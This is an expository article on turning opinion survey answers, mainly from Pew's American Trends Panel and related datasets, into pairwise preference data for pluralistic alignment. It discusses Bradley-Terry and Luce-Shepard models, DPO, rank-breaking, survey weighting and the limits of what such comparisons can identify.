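# Public opinion surveys as pairwise preference data for pluralistic alignment

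## What opinion surveys record and what preference training needs

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that treats disagreement among people as something a model should learn, instead of averaging it away as noise. It needs preference data from people who resemble a real population. Most preference data for AI comes from hired annotators or volunteer users, who do not represent any particular population. Opinion survey respondents are much more representative, so researchers have begun to convert survey answers into preference data.

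A pollster asks a person a question with a short list of answers and records the one they pick. Preference training uses pairwise comparisons, which are records that a person or group preferred one option to another. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "not sure" as a fourth answer. Four answers make six possible pairs. Someone who picks "too quickly" has arguably ranked it above the other three, which gives three of the six comparisons. We don't know whether that person would choose "about the right pace" over "too slowly", or how strongly they hold their opinion.

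A survey answer also may not express a preference. In the same survey, 20% of adults predicted that AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be "very negative", which is presumably not what they wanted. For them, "very negative is preferred to very positive" holds only if "preferred" means "is the statement I would endorse". Even that reading is strained for questions about behavior, such as whether the guns in a home are kept loaded.

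### How Pew runs a survey and stores the answers

Pew's main source of US opinion data is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Adults can join only by invitation. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, staff draw households at random from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses and invite the adult with the next birthday to fill in a first survey and then join. Panelists can answer online or, since mid-2024, by phone. Pew runs one or two surveys a month, called waves, and often sends them to only about half the panel.

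Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) covers Wave 198, from late August 2026. Of 5,602 sampled panelists, 5,166 (92%) responded. The cumulative response rate was 3% because it also includes losses at earlier stages. Of the people Pew first approached, 12% answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active when the wave began. The sample is "representative" in the sense that it was drawn at random and then statistically adjusted after heavy attrition.

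Pew corrects the sample by weighting it. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the adult population on characteristics including age, gender, education, race, religion, party, internet use and the 2024 vote, and trims the most extreme weights. Weighting reduces precision. An unweighted random sample of 5,166 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but Pew reports 1.6, the margin for a simple random sample of about 3,750. For the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, the margin is 7.5 points, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants a model to reflect young adults.

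The questions come in several formats, and what a comparison could mean depends on the format. The question about AI's impact on society uses an ordered scale, from "very positive" to "very negative", with "not sure" set apart at the end. On such a scale, a person's answer also suggests something about how they would rank the other options. Someone who chose "very negative" would presumably accept "somewhat negative" before "very positive". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that Pew keeps such scales in order, though it may reverse them for some respondents, and that it shuffles many other lists because people tend to favor answers near the top of a screen.

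An unordered list has no such structure. Few survey questions with unordered lists ask about preference outright, but one in the 2024 profile survey did. Pew Research Center (2025) asked "Which do you prefer for getting news?" and offered up to seven sources, from television to podcasts. Respondents saw only the sources they already used at least rarely, so two people who both chose television may have turned down quite different alternatives. A conversion that assumes everyone saw all seven sources would include comparisons that respondents never made.

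A question battery is a set of items that people answer together on the same scale. For the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt five things, including their own productivity and their relationships with other people, on a scale from "helps a lot" to "hurts a lot". A battery allows comparisons between items as well as between answers. For example, a person who chose "helps a lot" for productivity and "hurts a little" for relationships has implicitly ranked chatbots' effect on productivity above their effect on relationships. All these conversions use different statistical methods, which make different assumptions.

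Pew publishes most of this as files with one row per respondent. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) describes an identifier, QKEY, that links each person's answers across waves. It also describes fields starting with "F_", which hold demographic facts such as age, education, religion, party and income. Some of these are grouped into coarse bands to protect privacy (age has four). The weights usually apply to a single wave, so an analyst who combines several waves through QKEY has more answers from each person but may have no ready-made weights to make the combined sample represent the population.

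Missing answers have their own code, usually 99, which datasets tend to label "Refused". The label is slightly misleading because it can cover more than refusals. In its questionnaire on AI, Pew Research Center (2026) combines phone refusals, blank web answers and, where the list offered no "not sure", phone respondents who said they did not know. Where "not sure" was on the list, it is a real answer. On the pace of AI, 16% chose it, while fewer than 0.5% gave no answer. A careless conversion to preference pairs will treat both "not sure" and "Refused" as options that people who chose "too quickly" liked less.

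### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and the Integrated Values Survey

Three collections of survey answers recur in this research. The best known is OpinionQA, introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel surveys, fielded between 2017 and 2021. They report 1,498 questions, although their counts for each survey add up to 1,506. Each survey had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. They used individual answers and Pew's weights to compute answer shares (the fraction of a group that chose a given answer) for the US public and for 60 demographic groups.

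Santurkar and colleagues edited the questions lightly, dropping those whose wording depended on an earlier answer and splitting each battery into separate questions that make sense alone. Splitting suits a language model that reads one question at a time, but it hides that the same person rated all the items on one scale, which an analyst can recover only from the respondent-level data. The researchers left "Refused" out of the answer shares, since it has no place on a scale, and compared refusal rates separately.

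GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers at Anthropic released in 2023, extends the idea beyond the United States with about 2,500 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), notes that the dataset reports national answer distributions. A user can see what share of a country chose each answer, but cannot break the country down by age or see whether people who gave one answer also gave another.

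The Integrated Values Survey does allow this. It combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in one file with a row for each respondent. Both programs have interviewed national samples since 1981, and the file holds several hundred thousand interviews from more than a hundred countries. Unlike the other two, it was never packaged for language models, so researchers have to select and reword the questions themselves.

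### Preference pairs and what training does with them

A preference pair is a training example made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. If the prompt is the question on AI's pace, "too quickly" could be the preferred response and "too slowly" the dispreferred one. Usually, a model writes both responses and a human judge reads them side by side.

To learn from such pairs, most methods assume that each response has a reward, a number standing for how much a person or group values it. The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

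P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves it unchanged. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. The probability of preferring the option with the higher reward is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate model of the reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. The goal is a model that gives high-reward responses without straying far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. A parameter β sets the price of straying. For any reward, the best model under this trade-off has a known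 formula, and the formula also runs backwards: from a model's probabilities one can read off the reward for which that model would be the best one. Up to a constant, this implied reward is

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. In effect, each pair pushes the preferred response up relative to the dispreferred one, and pushes harder when the model still has the two in the wrong order.

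This procedure works the same way whether a researcher derived a pair from a Pew answer or the pair came from a judge who read two chatbot replies. That is convenient but a little dangerous. The procedure also assumes one reward for everybody, which Shirali and colleagues call the preference homogeneity assumption. That assumption is an awkward starting point for work meant to respect disagreement.

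### Three aims for one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "respecting disagreement", and later work has mostly kept its terms. Suppose a user asks a model whether AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew's February survey, 63% of US adults said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure.

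Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. "Too quickly" and "about the right pace" clearly have enough support to qualify. At 2%, "too slowly" would qualify only if there were suggestive evidence for it, so a survey can help identify the reasonable answers but isn't enough by itself.

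Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer from a stated perspective, such as that of a retired Republican. Researchers can use the demographic fields in Pew's files to check its answers against those of real people, although disagreement among retired Republicans complicates the comparison.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Asked a hundred times, the model should reply "too quickly" about 63 times and "too slowly" about twice. This aim fits surveys most naturally because its target is the answer shares themselves. The population has to be named, though. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still matches the overall 50% but is wrong by 60 points on each group.

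Preference training does not automatically produce distributional pluralism. Among Pew's respondents who chose either "too quickly" or "about the right pace", 77% chose "too quickly". Suppose that preference pairs split the same way and that the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then about 1.2. With β at 1, the DPO formula gives odds of 3.3 to 1 between the two answers, the same as in the population. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 160,000 to 1. Actual training runs may stop well short of that, but the objective favors a model that almost always gives the majority answer.

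### Why researchers turn to surveys anyway

The strongest reason to use opinion surveys is who answers them. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and found that OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. These groups resembled the crowdworkers OpenAI had reported using for an earlier model, almost none of whom were 65 or older. All nine models also poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65. Those models are long out of date, but the recruiting problem is not specific to them. A random sample of addresses reaches widowed people and regular churchgoers better than a crowdwork platform does.

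Surveys also record who gave each answer, using categories that stay fairly stable from wave to wave. Collections of choices between AI responses often lack this information, although some newer ones include it. Existing survey data is also cheap for researchers to use because the pollster has already paid to collect it. Pew's finished datasets, for example, are free to download. Pew offered each Wave 198 respondent between $5 and $20, so the incentives alone came to somewhere between $26,000 and $103,000, not counting recruitment, interviewers or questionnaire testing.

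None of the three collections was made for training. Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and warned against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Sorensen and colleagues, however, listed training on a population's survey data as a promising route to distributional pluralism, though they said it was unclear how well the result would carry over to new questions.

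## Statistical ways of turning survey answers into pairwise comparisons

Suppose 100 people answer a question with three options, and 50 choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C. A researcher can turn these answers into pairwise comparisons in at least three ways: treat each chosen answer as preferred to the unchosen ones, calculate rewards from the answer shares, or compare the most popular answer with another picked at random. A separate method, which statisticians developed long before surveys were used to train chatbots, compares the items that people rated in a question battery.

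### Counting the chosen answer against the others

The most direct method assumes that each person prefers the answer they chose to every other answer. The 50 people who chose A each supply two comparisons, A over B and A over C. Those who chose B supply B over A and B over C, and those who chose C supply C over A and C over B. That makes 200 comparisons. Eighty of them are between A and B, and A wins 50 of those, or 62.5%.

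That figure excludes the 20 people who chose C. If C were removed and they had to pick A or B, A would still get 62.5% of the vote only if they split 5 to 3 in its favor, as the other 80 did. We can't tell from the answer shares whether they would.

Statisticians call this kind of conversion rank-breaking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) defines it as extracting pairwise comparisons from partial rankings and analyzing them as if they were independent. A survey answer is about the simplest partial ranking, with one option on top and the others below it in no known order. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), which studies how a seller can learn which products to offer, applies rank-breaking to single choices. A customer who picks *a* from *a*, *b* and *c* adds one win for *a* over *b* and one for *a* over *c*.

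Because the comparisons come from individuals, researchers can label each one with the person's age, party and survey weight. But questions with more options produce more comparisons. An answer to a five-option question supplies four pairs, compared with one for a yes-or-no question. A researcher who pools all the pairs into one training set therefore gives the five-option question four times the influence, probably without meaning to.

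### Calculating rewards from answer shares

The Luce-Shepard model goes from rewards to choices. If S is the list of options, then

P(i chosen from S) = exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)), summing over every option j in S

Shirali and colleagues apply it in reverse to Pew data, estimating a group's rewards from the share of the group that chose each option. An option's reward is the logarithm of its share, plus any constant. In the example, A has a reward of log 0.5 = −0.69, B has −1.20 and C has −1.61. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap of 0.51 between A and B into a 62.5% chance that A is preferred to B.

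This is the same number as before, and it isn't a coincidence. Taking the exponential of a log share gives back the share, so

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625

Counting gave 50 / (50 + 30), which is the same fraction. The two methods agree for every pair of options on a list of any length.

| Pair | People who chose one of the two | Share of them who chose the first | Reward gap |
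|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| A against C | 70 | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| B against C | 50 | 60.0% | 0.41 |

The three rows are also consistent with one another. Multiplying the odds of A over B (5 to 3) by the odds of B over C (3 to 2) gives 5 to 2, which matches the counted odds of A over C. One set of rewards therefore reproduces the odds in all three rows, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the 200 counted comparisons would give the Luce-Shepard rewards.

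This arithmetic works whether or not the model is true, but reading 62.5% as the result of a real contest between A and B requires the model. The model assumes Luce's choice axiom, which *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes as the condition that selecting one object over another does not depend on which other objects are present. (The same model is called Plackett–Luce when it also covers full rankings.) Under this axiom, if C were removed, its supporters would divide between A and B in proportion to the support each already has.

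If the axiom holds, counting is a sound way to estimate the pairwise win rate. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* bounds the error. If v people chose either of the two options, the chance that the counted win rate is too high by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²), and the same bound applies to its being too low. With 80 such people, the bound on overshooting by ten percentage points is 20%, which is a weak guarantee. With 800, the bound on overshooting by five points is under 2%.

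The bound holds even if the list varies from person to person, as long as every list includes both options and people choose from their own list in the way the model predicts. Pew's question about preferred news sources used personalized lists and probably breaks the second condition, because the people who had both television and podcasts on their lists were not a random sample of the people whose preferences the researcher wants to know.

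In a random utility model, a person's liking for each option is a fixed score plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Luce-Shepard is the special case in which the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) reports that for random utility models in general, which need not satisfy the axiom, there is no consistent way to break rankings into pairs, meaning no way that is sure to approach the truth as the sample grows.

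Luce and Shepard used noise to model one person, who might choose differently on another day. In a survey, each person answers once, and most of the spread presumably comes from people who disagree and would still disagree tomorrow. When a researcher calculates "the group's reward" for B, the 30 people who chose B are treated as random variation in a single chooser's answers. That may be a tolerable simplification for a fairly uniform group, but it describes a divided one poorly.

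When the options form a scale, an answer also implies preferences among the options the respondent didn't choose. Choosing "too quickly", for example, implies a preference for "about the right pace" over "too slowly". Adding these implied pairs turns the answer into a longer partial ranking, which the guarantee for single choices doesn't cover. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* warns that the common practice of extracting every available pair and weighting them all equally can leave an error that persists even with unlimited data and even when the Plackett-Luce model is true. A researcher who adds inferred pairs would have to work out new weights for them.

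### Setting the most popular answer against a random other

The crudest conversion records only which answer was most popular. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built training pairs this way from the GlobalOpinionQA answers of five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan). For each question, they used the most popular answer in each country as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other option as the dispreferred one.

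In the example, this makes A the winner of every pair, against B half the time and against C the other half. The answers of the 50 people who chose B or C are lost, and no pair compares B with C. Shares of 98%, 1% and 1% would have produced the same pairs, as would 34%, 33% and 33%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option that never loses has no finite reward, because any finite gap in reward still leaves it some chance of losing.

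Small sampling errors can also have large effects when only the top answer is kept. If A has 41% and B has 40%, we can't tell which is ahead from a survey with a margin of error of 1.6 points. A's win rate calculated from the counts would be about 51%, and a slightly different sample might make it 49%. If only the top answer is kept, the same change in the sample turns every pair from "A wins" to "B wins".

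The method needs only published shares, yields one short pair per question, and preserves disagreement between groups whenever their most popular answers differ. Ramesh and colleagues put the country into the prompt, so the model could learn that Nigeria's top answer differs from Japan's. But their stated goal is to align the model to each country's probabilities over the options, and this conversion discards those probabilities. Pairs that record only the winner can at best teach a model which answer is most common in each country, which falls well short of distributional pluralism.

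### Comparing the items in a question battery

The battery method starts with a person's ratings of several items on a common scale. In *A paired comparison approach for the analysis of sets of Likert-scale responses*, Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2007) record which item in each pair the person rated higher, then fit a paired-comparison model to the results.

Dittrich and Hatzinger's course slides, *Paired Comparison Preference Models* (2011), give an example of turning ratings into pairwise comparisons. In 1996 the British Household Panel Study asked people how concerned they were about the destruction of the ozone layer, the high rate of unemployment and declining moral standards, on a scale from 1 (a great deal) to 4 (not at all). If a respondent answers 1, 4 and 4, the ozone layer ranks above unemployment, the ozone layer ranks above moral standards, and unemployment and moral standards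 tie. Dittrich and Hatzinger write this as the pattern (1, 1, 0), with a 0 for the tie.

To fit the model, they give each item a "worth", a positive number, with all the worths adding up to 1. The logarithm of an item's worth plays the part of its reward. The probability of a whole pattern is proportional to a product with one factor for each pair of items. For the respondent above, with the items numbered in the order given, it is

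P(1, 1, 0) ∝ √(w₁/w₂) · √(w₁/w₃) · γ

where w₁ is the worth of the ozone layer and so on, and γ governs how common ties are. If the respondent had rated unemployment above the ozone layer, the first fraction would be upside down. The software looks for the worths and the γ that make the observed patterns as likely as possible. Converted from the slides' estimates, the worths are about 0.41 for moral standards, 0.36 for unemployment and 0.22 for the ozone layer, so the respondent in the example was unusual.

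Ties matter a lot here. When Dittrich and Hatzinger added a parameter for them, the deviance, a standard measure of how badly a model fits, fell by 3,350. A fall of about 4 would have been statistically significant. A format with one preferred and one dispreferred response more or less requires researchers to drop ties, which discards a large part of what people said.

The model treats each person's full pattern as one observation because their comparisons are not independent. Someone who rates the ozone layer above unemployment, and unemployment above moral standards, must also have rated the ozone layer above moral standards. Three items with no ties give eight patterns, but two of them are circular and cannot come from any set of ratings. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011) note in *prefmod*, a talk on their software for these models, that fitting pairs derived from rankings as if they were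 independent gives biased estimates. Standard preference training treats pairs as independent, so using it on comparisons from a battery is likely to introduce some distortion of this kind.

#### The environmental survey

Dittrich and colleagues applied their method to the 2000 round of the International Social Survey Programme, which was about the environment. The data come with the software, and the manual, *prefmod* (Hatzinger and Maier, 2025), describes them. The file covers 1,595 people in Great Britain and Austria, who rated six dangers to the environment:

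- air pollution caused by cars
- air pollution caused by industry
- pesticides and chemicals used in farming
- pollution of the country's rivers, lakes and streams
- a rise in the world's temperature
- modifying the genes of certain crops

The scale had five points, from "extremely dangerous" to "not dangerous at all". Six items make 15 pairs, so each person who rated all six supplies 15 comparisons, some of them ties. The manual reproduces a simplified form of the 2007 analysis, in which every pair has its own tie parameter and the analyst can test whether men and women rank the dangers differently. The analysis requires a lot of computation because each pair can differ by up to four steps in either direction. With six items, the software begins with a table of 531,441 rows. Hatzinger and Maier suggest using at most seven items with a five-point scale.

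In *Modelling the latent class structure of multiple Likert items*, Francis later used the same six items to look for types of respondent. A conventional analysis of the ratings found six types. People in the three largest types (51%, 24% and 12% of respondents) hardly distinguished between the six dangers and differed mainly in how dangerous they thought everything was. An analysis of the comparisons found four types, and in the largest there was again little difference between the items. Comparing items therefore yields little information for most of these people. The abstract of *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* describes the same problem in research on values, where people asked to rate a set of popular things tend to rate them all alike.

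Comparisons between items also lose the overall level of a person's ratings. Someone who calls all six dangers extreme and someone who dismisses all six both produce 15 ties. This loss is useful for some purposes. According to Francis, critics of raw ratings argue that people use rating scales differently, and that younger people and men, for example, may be more likely to pick the end points. Comparing a person's ratings only with each other removes much of the effect of these differences.

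Francis's version of the model recovers some of the lost information by also using the number of steps between two ratings. If a person rates industry three steps above modified crops, the log-odds in the model are three times what they would be for one step. However, this version assumes that all steps are equally large, and it gives more weight to people who favor the end points. Both versions require every item to have the same response scale.

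#### Answers and items

The three methods for single questions compare answers, while the battery method compares the items that people rated. If someone picks A on a single question, their answer doesn't show how they would rank B and C, so any comparison between those two has to come from other people. A battery that asks someone to rate six dangers yields 15 comparisons, including ties, from that person's own ratings. In this respect, a battery is much closer to the side-by-side judgments that preference training was designed for.

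The meaning of a comparison depends on the rating scale. People who rate industrial pollution above modified crops consider it more dangerous, not preferable, so the pair makes sense as a training example only under a prompt such as "Which is worse for the environment?" Other sets of questions are easier to use because they measure liking. The manual for *prefmod* also includes an extract from the 1993 General Social Survey in which 1,597 Americans rated 18 kinds of music from "like it very much" to "dislike it very much", so a higher rating for jazz than for rap is a preference in the ordinary sense.

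Either way, the researcher compares short labels, such as "jazz" or "too quickly", while chatbot users mostly read paragraphs. Some researchers have therefore had a language model write fuller responses.

### Grouping before or after converting

A population usually contains groups that disagree, and the result can depend on whether the researcher merges the groups before or after converting their answers. Take two groups of equal size. In the first, 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. In the second, 5% choose A, 30% choose B and 65% choose C.

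Pooled, they give A 32.5%, B 30% and C 37.5%. Counting or the Luce-Shepard formula then ranks C first, A second and B last. The alternative is to calculate the win rates within each group and average them afterwards:

| Pair | First group | Second group | Average of the two | Pooled before converting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 33% | 86% | 60% | 48% |
| B against C | 75% | 32% | 53% | 44% |
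| A against C | 86% | 7% | 46% | 46% |

Now B beats both A and C and moves from last place to first. Averaging the two groups' rewards also ranks B first, at −1.20, compared with −1.37 for C and −1.75 for A.

This happens because a comparison between two options counts only the people who chose one of them. Suppose two groups, each with 100 people, chose among A, B and C. In the first group, 90 people chose A or B, and A won by 60 to 30. In the second, only 35 did, and B won by 30 to 5. Adding the counts gives A a narrow lead, 65 to 60, because the first group supplied most of the comparisons. Averaging the percentages gives the groups equal influence. In effect, it assumes that the 65 people in the second group who chose C would favor B over A by 6 to 1, like the rest of their group. Adding the counts assumes that they would split almost evenly, like the two groups combined.

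I would trust the within-group figure more if the groups have different tastes. It lets the likely second choice of C's supporters vary by group, which seems more realistic in a polarized population than one ratio for everybody. It's still a guess about people who never said how they felt about A and B.

No single set of rewards can reproduce the averaged figures, either. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, if B beats A 60% of the time and A beats C 46% of the time, B must beat C 56% of the time, but the table has 53%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model itself. If the formula describes each group correctly, it usually can't also describe the population, so a researcher has to decide whether to apply it to the groups or to the population.

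A researcher can easily pool the groups by mistake. They might convert every respondent's answer into pairs, label each pair with the respondent's group, and put all the pairs into one file. Training on that file without weighting the pairs pools the groups despite the labels, because the first group supplies 90 of the 125 comparisons between A and B. To get the averaged result, the researcher has to weight the pairs so that the weights on each group's comparisons between A and B add up to the group's share of the population.

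### Choices left to the researcher

Researchers have to choose how to group respondents, using only the characteristics recorded in the data. Shirali and colleagues used party leaning in their re-analysis of 19 Pew surveys. Members of smaller, more specific groups are more likely to have the same tastes, but the percentage of the group choosing each answer is then a less reliable estimate, and taking logarithms magnifies the errors in small percentages. An answer that rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of a group gains as much reward as one that rises from 10% to 50%, even though the first change is only about one person in a group of 250. If nobody in the group chose an answer, its reward is minus infinity, and the researcher has to drop the answer or add a fraction of a response to its count.

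**Weights.** The conversion should include survey weights, which can change the result noticeably. Suppose that in the opening example the people who chose A have an average weight of 0.8, because the survey reached too many people like them, and everyone else has an average weight of 1.2. The 50 people who chose A now count as 40 and the 30 who chose B count as 36, so A's win rate against B falls from 62.5% to 53%. When researchers count individual choices, they can weight each training pair by its respondent's survey weight. When they keep only the most popular answer, weights matter only if they change which answer is most popular.

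**"Refused" and "Don't know".** Shirali and colleagues discard empty answers and "Refused", and report that dropping "Refused" didn't affect their results because so few people chose it. "Not sure" is harder to handle. On Pew's question about the pace of AI, keeping it doesn't change the comparison between "too quickly" and "about the right pace", because the calculation for a pair uses only the shares of those two answers. But it adds new comparisons, including one in which "not sure" (16%) beats "too slowly" (2%) 89% of the time, and it's hard to say what preference that expresses. And if the researcher pairs the top answer with one of the other three at random, "not sure" will be the dispreferred response in about a third of the pairs, which would teach a model to avoid admitting uncertainty.

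Research on shopping offers a precedent for keeping "not sure" as an option. In *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves*, buying nothing is an option with its own score. According to the paper, using that option as the baseline for all the others gives poor estimates when customers rarely choose it. The same would be true of "not sure" on a question where nearly everyone has an opinion.

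In a battery of questions, a "don't know" on one item removes only the comparisons that involve that item. To account for the missing comparisons, Hatzinger and Dittrich add up the probabilities of all the complete response patterns that fit the answers the person did give. They can also let the chance of a missing answer depend on the preference itself. They tried this on a survey in which 98 Viennese students compared four hostile statements about foreigners, a subject on which whether people answer may well be related to their opinion.

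**Questions with two options** are the easiest to convert. Everyone who answers has compared both options, so option A's win rate is its share of the answers, and nobody has to guess how a third option's supporters would have voted. For the same reason, averaging the groups' win rates, weighted by size, gives the same result as pooling their answers, but averaging their rewards may not. For example, if three groups are the same size and A has 99% support in one and 25% in each of the other two, A narrowly loses the pooled vote with just under 50% but has a much higher average reward than the other option.

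Two-option questions can't be used to study how the choice of alternatives affects a ranking, since each option can be compared with only one other. That is presumably why Shirali and colleagues left them out when they tested how sensitive Borda scores are to the way alternatives are sampled.

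## What survey-derived comparisons cannot identify

Weights and groups can correct for who answered a survey, but they can't supply answers that nobody gave. Suppose 40% of people choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. If everyone who chose C ranks B second, B beats A 60 to 40 head-to-head. If they all rank A second, A wins 65 to 35. The answer shares are identical in the two cases, so the Luce-Shepard model gives A 40 / (40 + 35), or 53%, in both.

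### Second choices

Without a model, the shares give only a range for A's win rate against B. The rate is at least A's own share, and at most that share plus the share of everyone who chose neither. On Pew's question about the pace of AI, "too quickly" would beat "about the right pace" with between 63% and 81% of the vote, so the calculated 77% is off by at most 14 points. For "about the right pace" against "too slowly", the range is 19% to 98%, which is too wide to determine which would win.

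The single figure of 53% comes from the Luce-Shepard model's assumption that the random parts of a person's liking for different options are independent. Under this assumption, C's supporters split between A and B in the same 40 to 35 ratio as everyone else, which gives A another 13 points and B another 12. The assumption is least plausible when two options are similar. If A is "leave AI companies alone", B is "regulate them" and C is "regulate them strictly", few of C's supporters would pick A second.

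A Bradley-Terry model fits pairs counted from a single question perfectly even if every one of C's supporters ranks B second, so a good statistical fit is no reassurance. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit is perfect whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently. Counting pairs is equivalent to drawing winners according to the answer shares, drawing losers at random from the list of options, and discarding any draw that matches an option with itself.

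The best defense of the model is that it gives an intermediate estimate where the survey provides no information, and that converting responses separately within each group improves that estimate. A pollster could also ask people for their second choice. With three options, that one extra question would give each respondent's full ranking.

### Ordered scales

One of the Pew questions that Shirali and colleagues analyze asked people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. Someone who answers "very likely" is presumably closer to "somewhat likely" than to "not at all likely". The Luce-Shepard formula does not use this information, so a researcher could shuffle the labels on the scale and get the same rewards.

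The formula compares two answers only by how many respondents chose each, which can reverse a result. Suppose "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not too likely" get 20% each and "not at all likely" gets 40%. By the formula, "not at all likely" beats "not too likely" by 2 to 1. But the 40% who chose "very likely" or "somewhat likely" would surely prefer "not too likely" to "not at all likely", and if they do, "not too likely" wins by 60 to 40.

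Single-peaked models use the order of the options by assuming that each person has a favorite point on a line and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Statistical versions, called unfolding models, estimate where the people and the options stand on the line. With four options, a person who picks one end of the scale has implicitly ranked all of them, which gives six comparisons instead of three. A person who picks "somewhat likely" gives four. We know that they would take "not too likely" over "not at all likely", but we can't tell whether "very likely" or "not too likely" comes second unless we also assume something about distances. We can always tell which of two neighboring options a person prefers, because their pick falls on one side or the other of the boundary between the two.

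Unfolding assumes that the answers fall along a single line. Pew's question had a fifth answer, "I do not expect to purchase a vehicle", which has no place on that line, and opinions on a subject may need more than one line to describe them. Still, Shirali and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the same idea, under the name "ideal points", to personalize language models.

A more basic objection applies to both models. People who choose "very likely" are reporting that it is true of them, not judging it better than "not at all likely." An unfolding model can accommodate this if "distance" means how badly an answer would misdescribe a person. That makes sense for one person at a time, and perhaps for training a model to imitate respondents, but less sense when a researcher averages over a population. The answer with the best average is the one that misdescribes people least on average.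 It may be a middle answer that fits hardly anyone, and respondents haven't said they want a chatbot to give it.

### Strength of preference

Suppose people choose between only two options, X and Y, so second choices and scales don't matter. In a group that makes up 40% of the population, 98% choose X, while 15% of everyone else does. Overall, 48% of people choose X, so Y narrowly wins. But when a researcher converts each group's shares into rewards, X leads by 3.89 in the smaller group and trails by 1.73 in the larger one. The average reward, weighted by group size, is about 0.52 higher for X.

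X comes out ahead because the smaller group is nearly unanimous, and the conversion treats agreement within a group as strength of feeling. But people can agree about things they hardly care about. A person who picked X 98 times out of 100 would probably prefer it strongly, while 98 people who each picked it once may all prefer it only slightly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example in which the error goes the other way. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom are well off. They would mildly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The poorer minority needs the information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though including it would do more good on average. Choices record which option each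 person preferred, and in this example the direction alone is misleading. (The same paper notes that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the loss of intensity isn't always a bad thing.)

Even the direction of a comparison can be less informative than it looks. A 70 to 30 result for X over Y could come from at least three different populations. In one, 70% of people firmly prefer X and 30% firmly prefer Y. In another, everyone leans toward X but would pick Y three times in ten. In a third, 40% prefer X, nobody prefers Y, and the remaining 60% have no preference and picked at random because they had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these populations, however many people take part. The difference matters to chatbot developers because a firm split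 might call for different answers to different users, random wavering is something to average away, and a widespread lack of preference might be a reason to ask the user a question.

### What training on a mixed population recovers

Shirali and colleagues use a cycle to prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be one itself. They multiply the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then do the same in the opposite direction, with C beating B, B beating A and A beating C. Under any single Bradley-Terry model the two products are equal, because each option wins once in both and the pairs are the same. Averaging win rates over groups can break this equality. In the earlier example of two groups who split 60–30–10 and 5–30–65, the averaged win rates give a product of 11.6% in one direction and 12.9% in the other.

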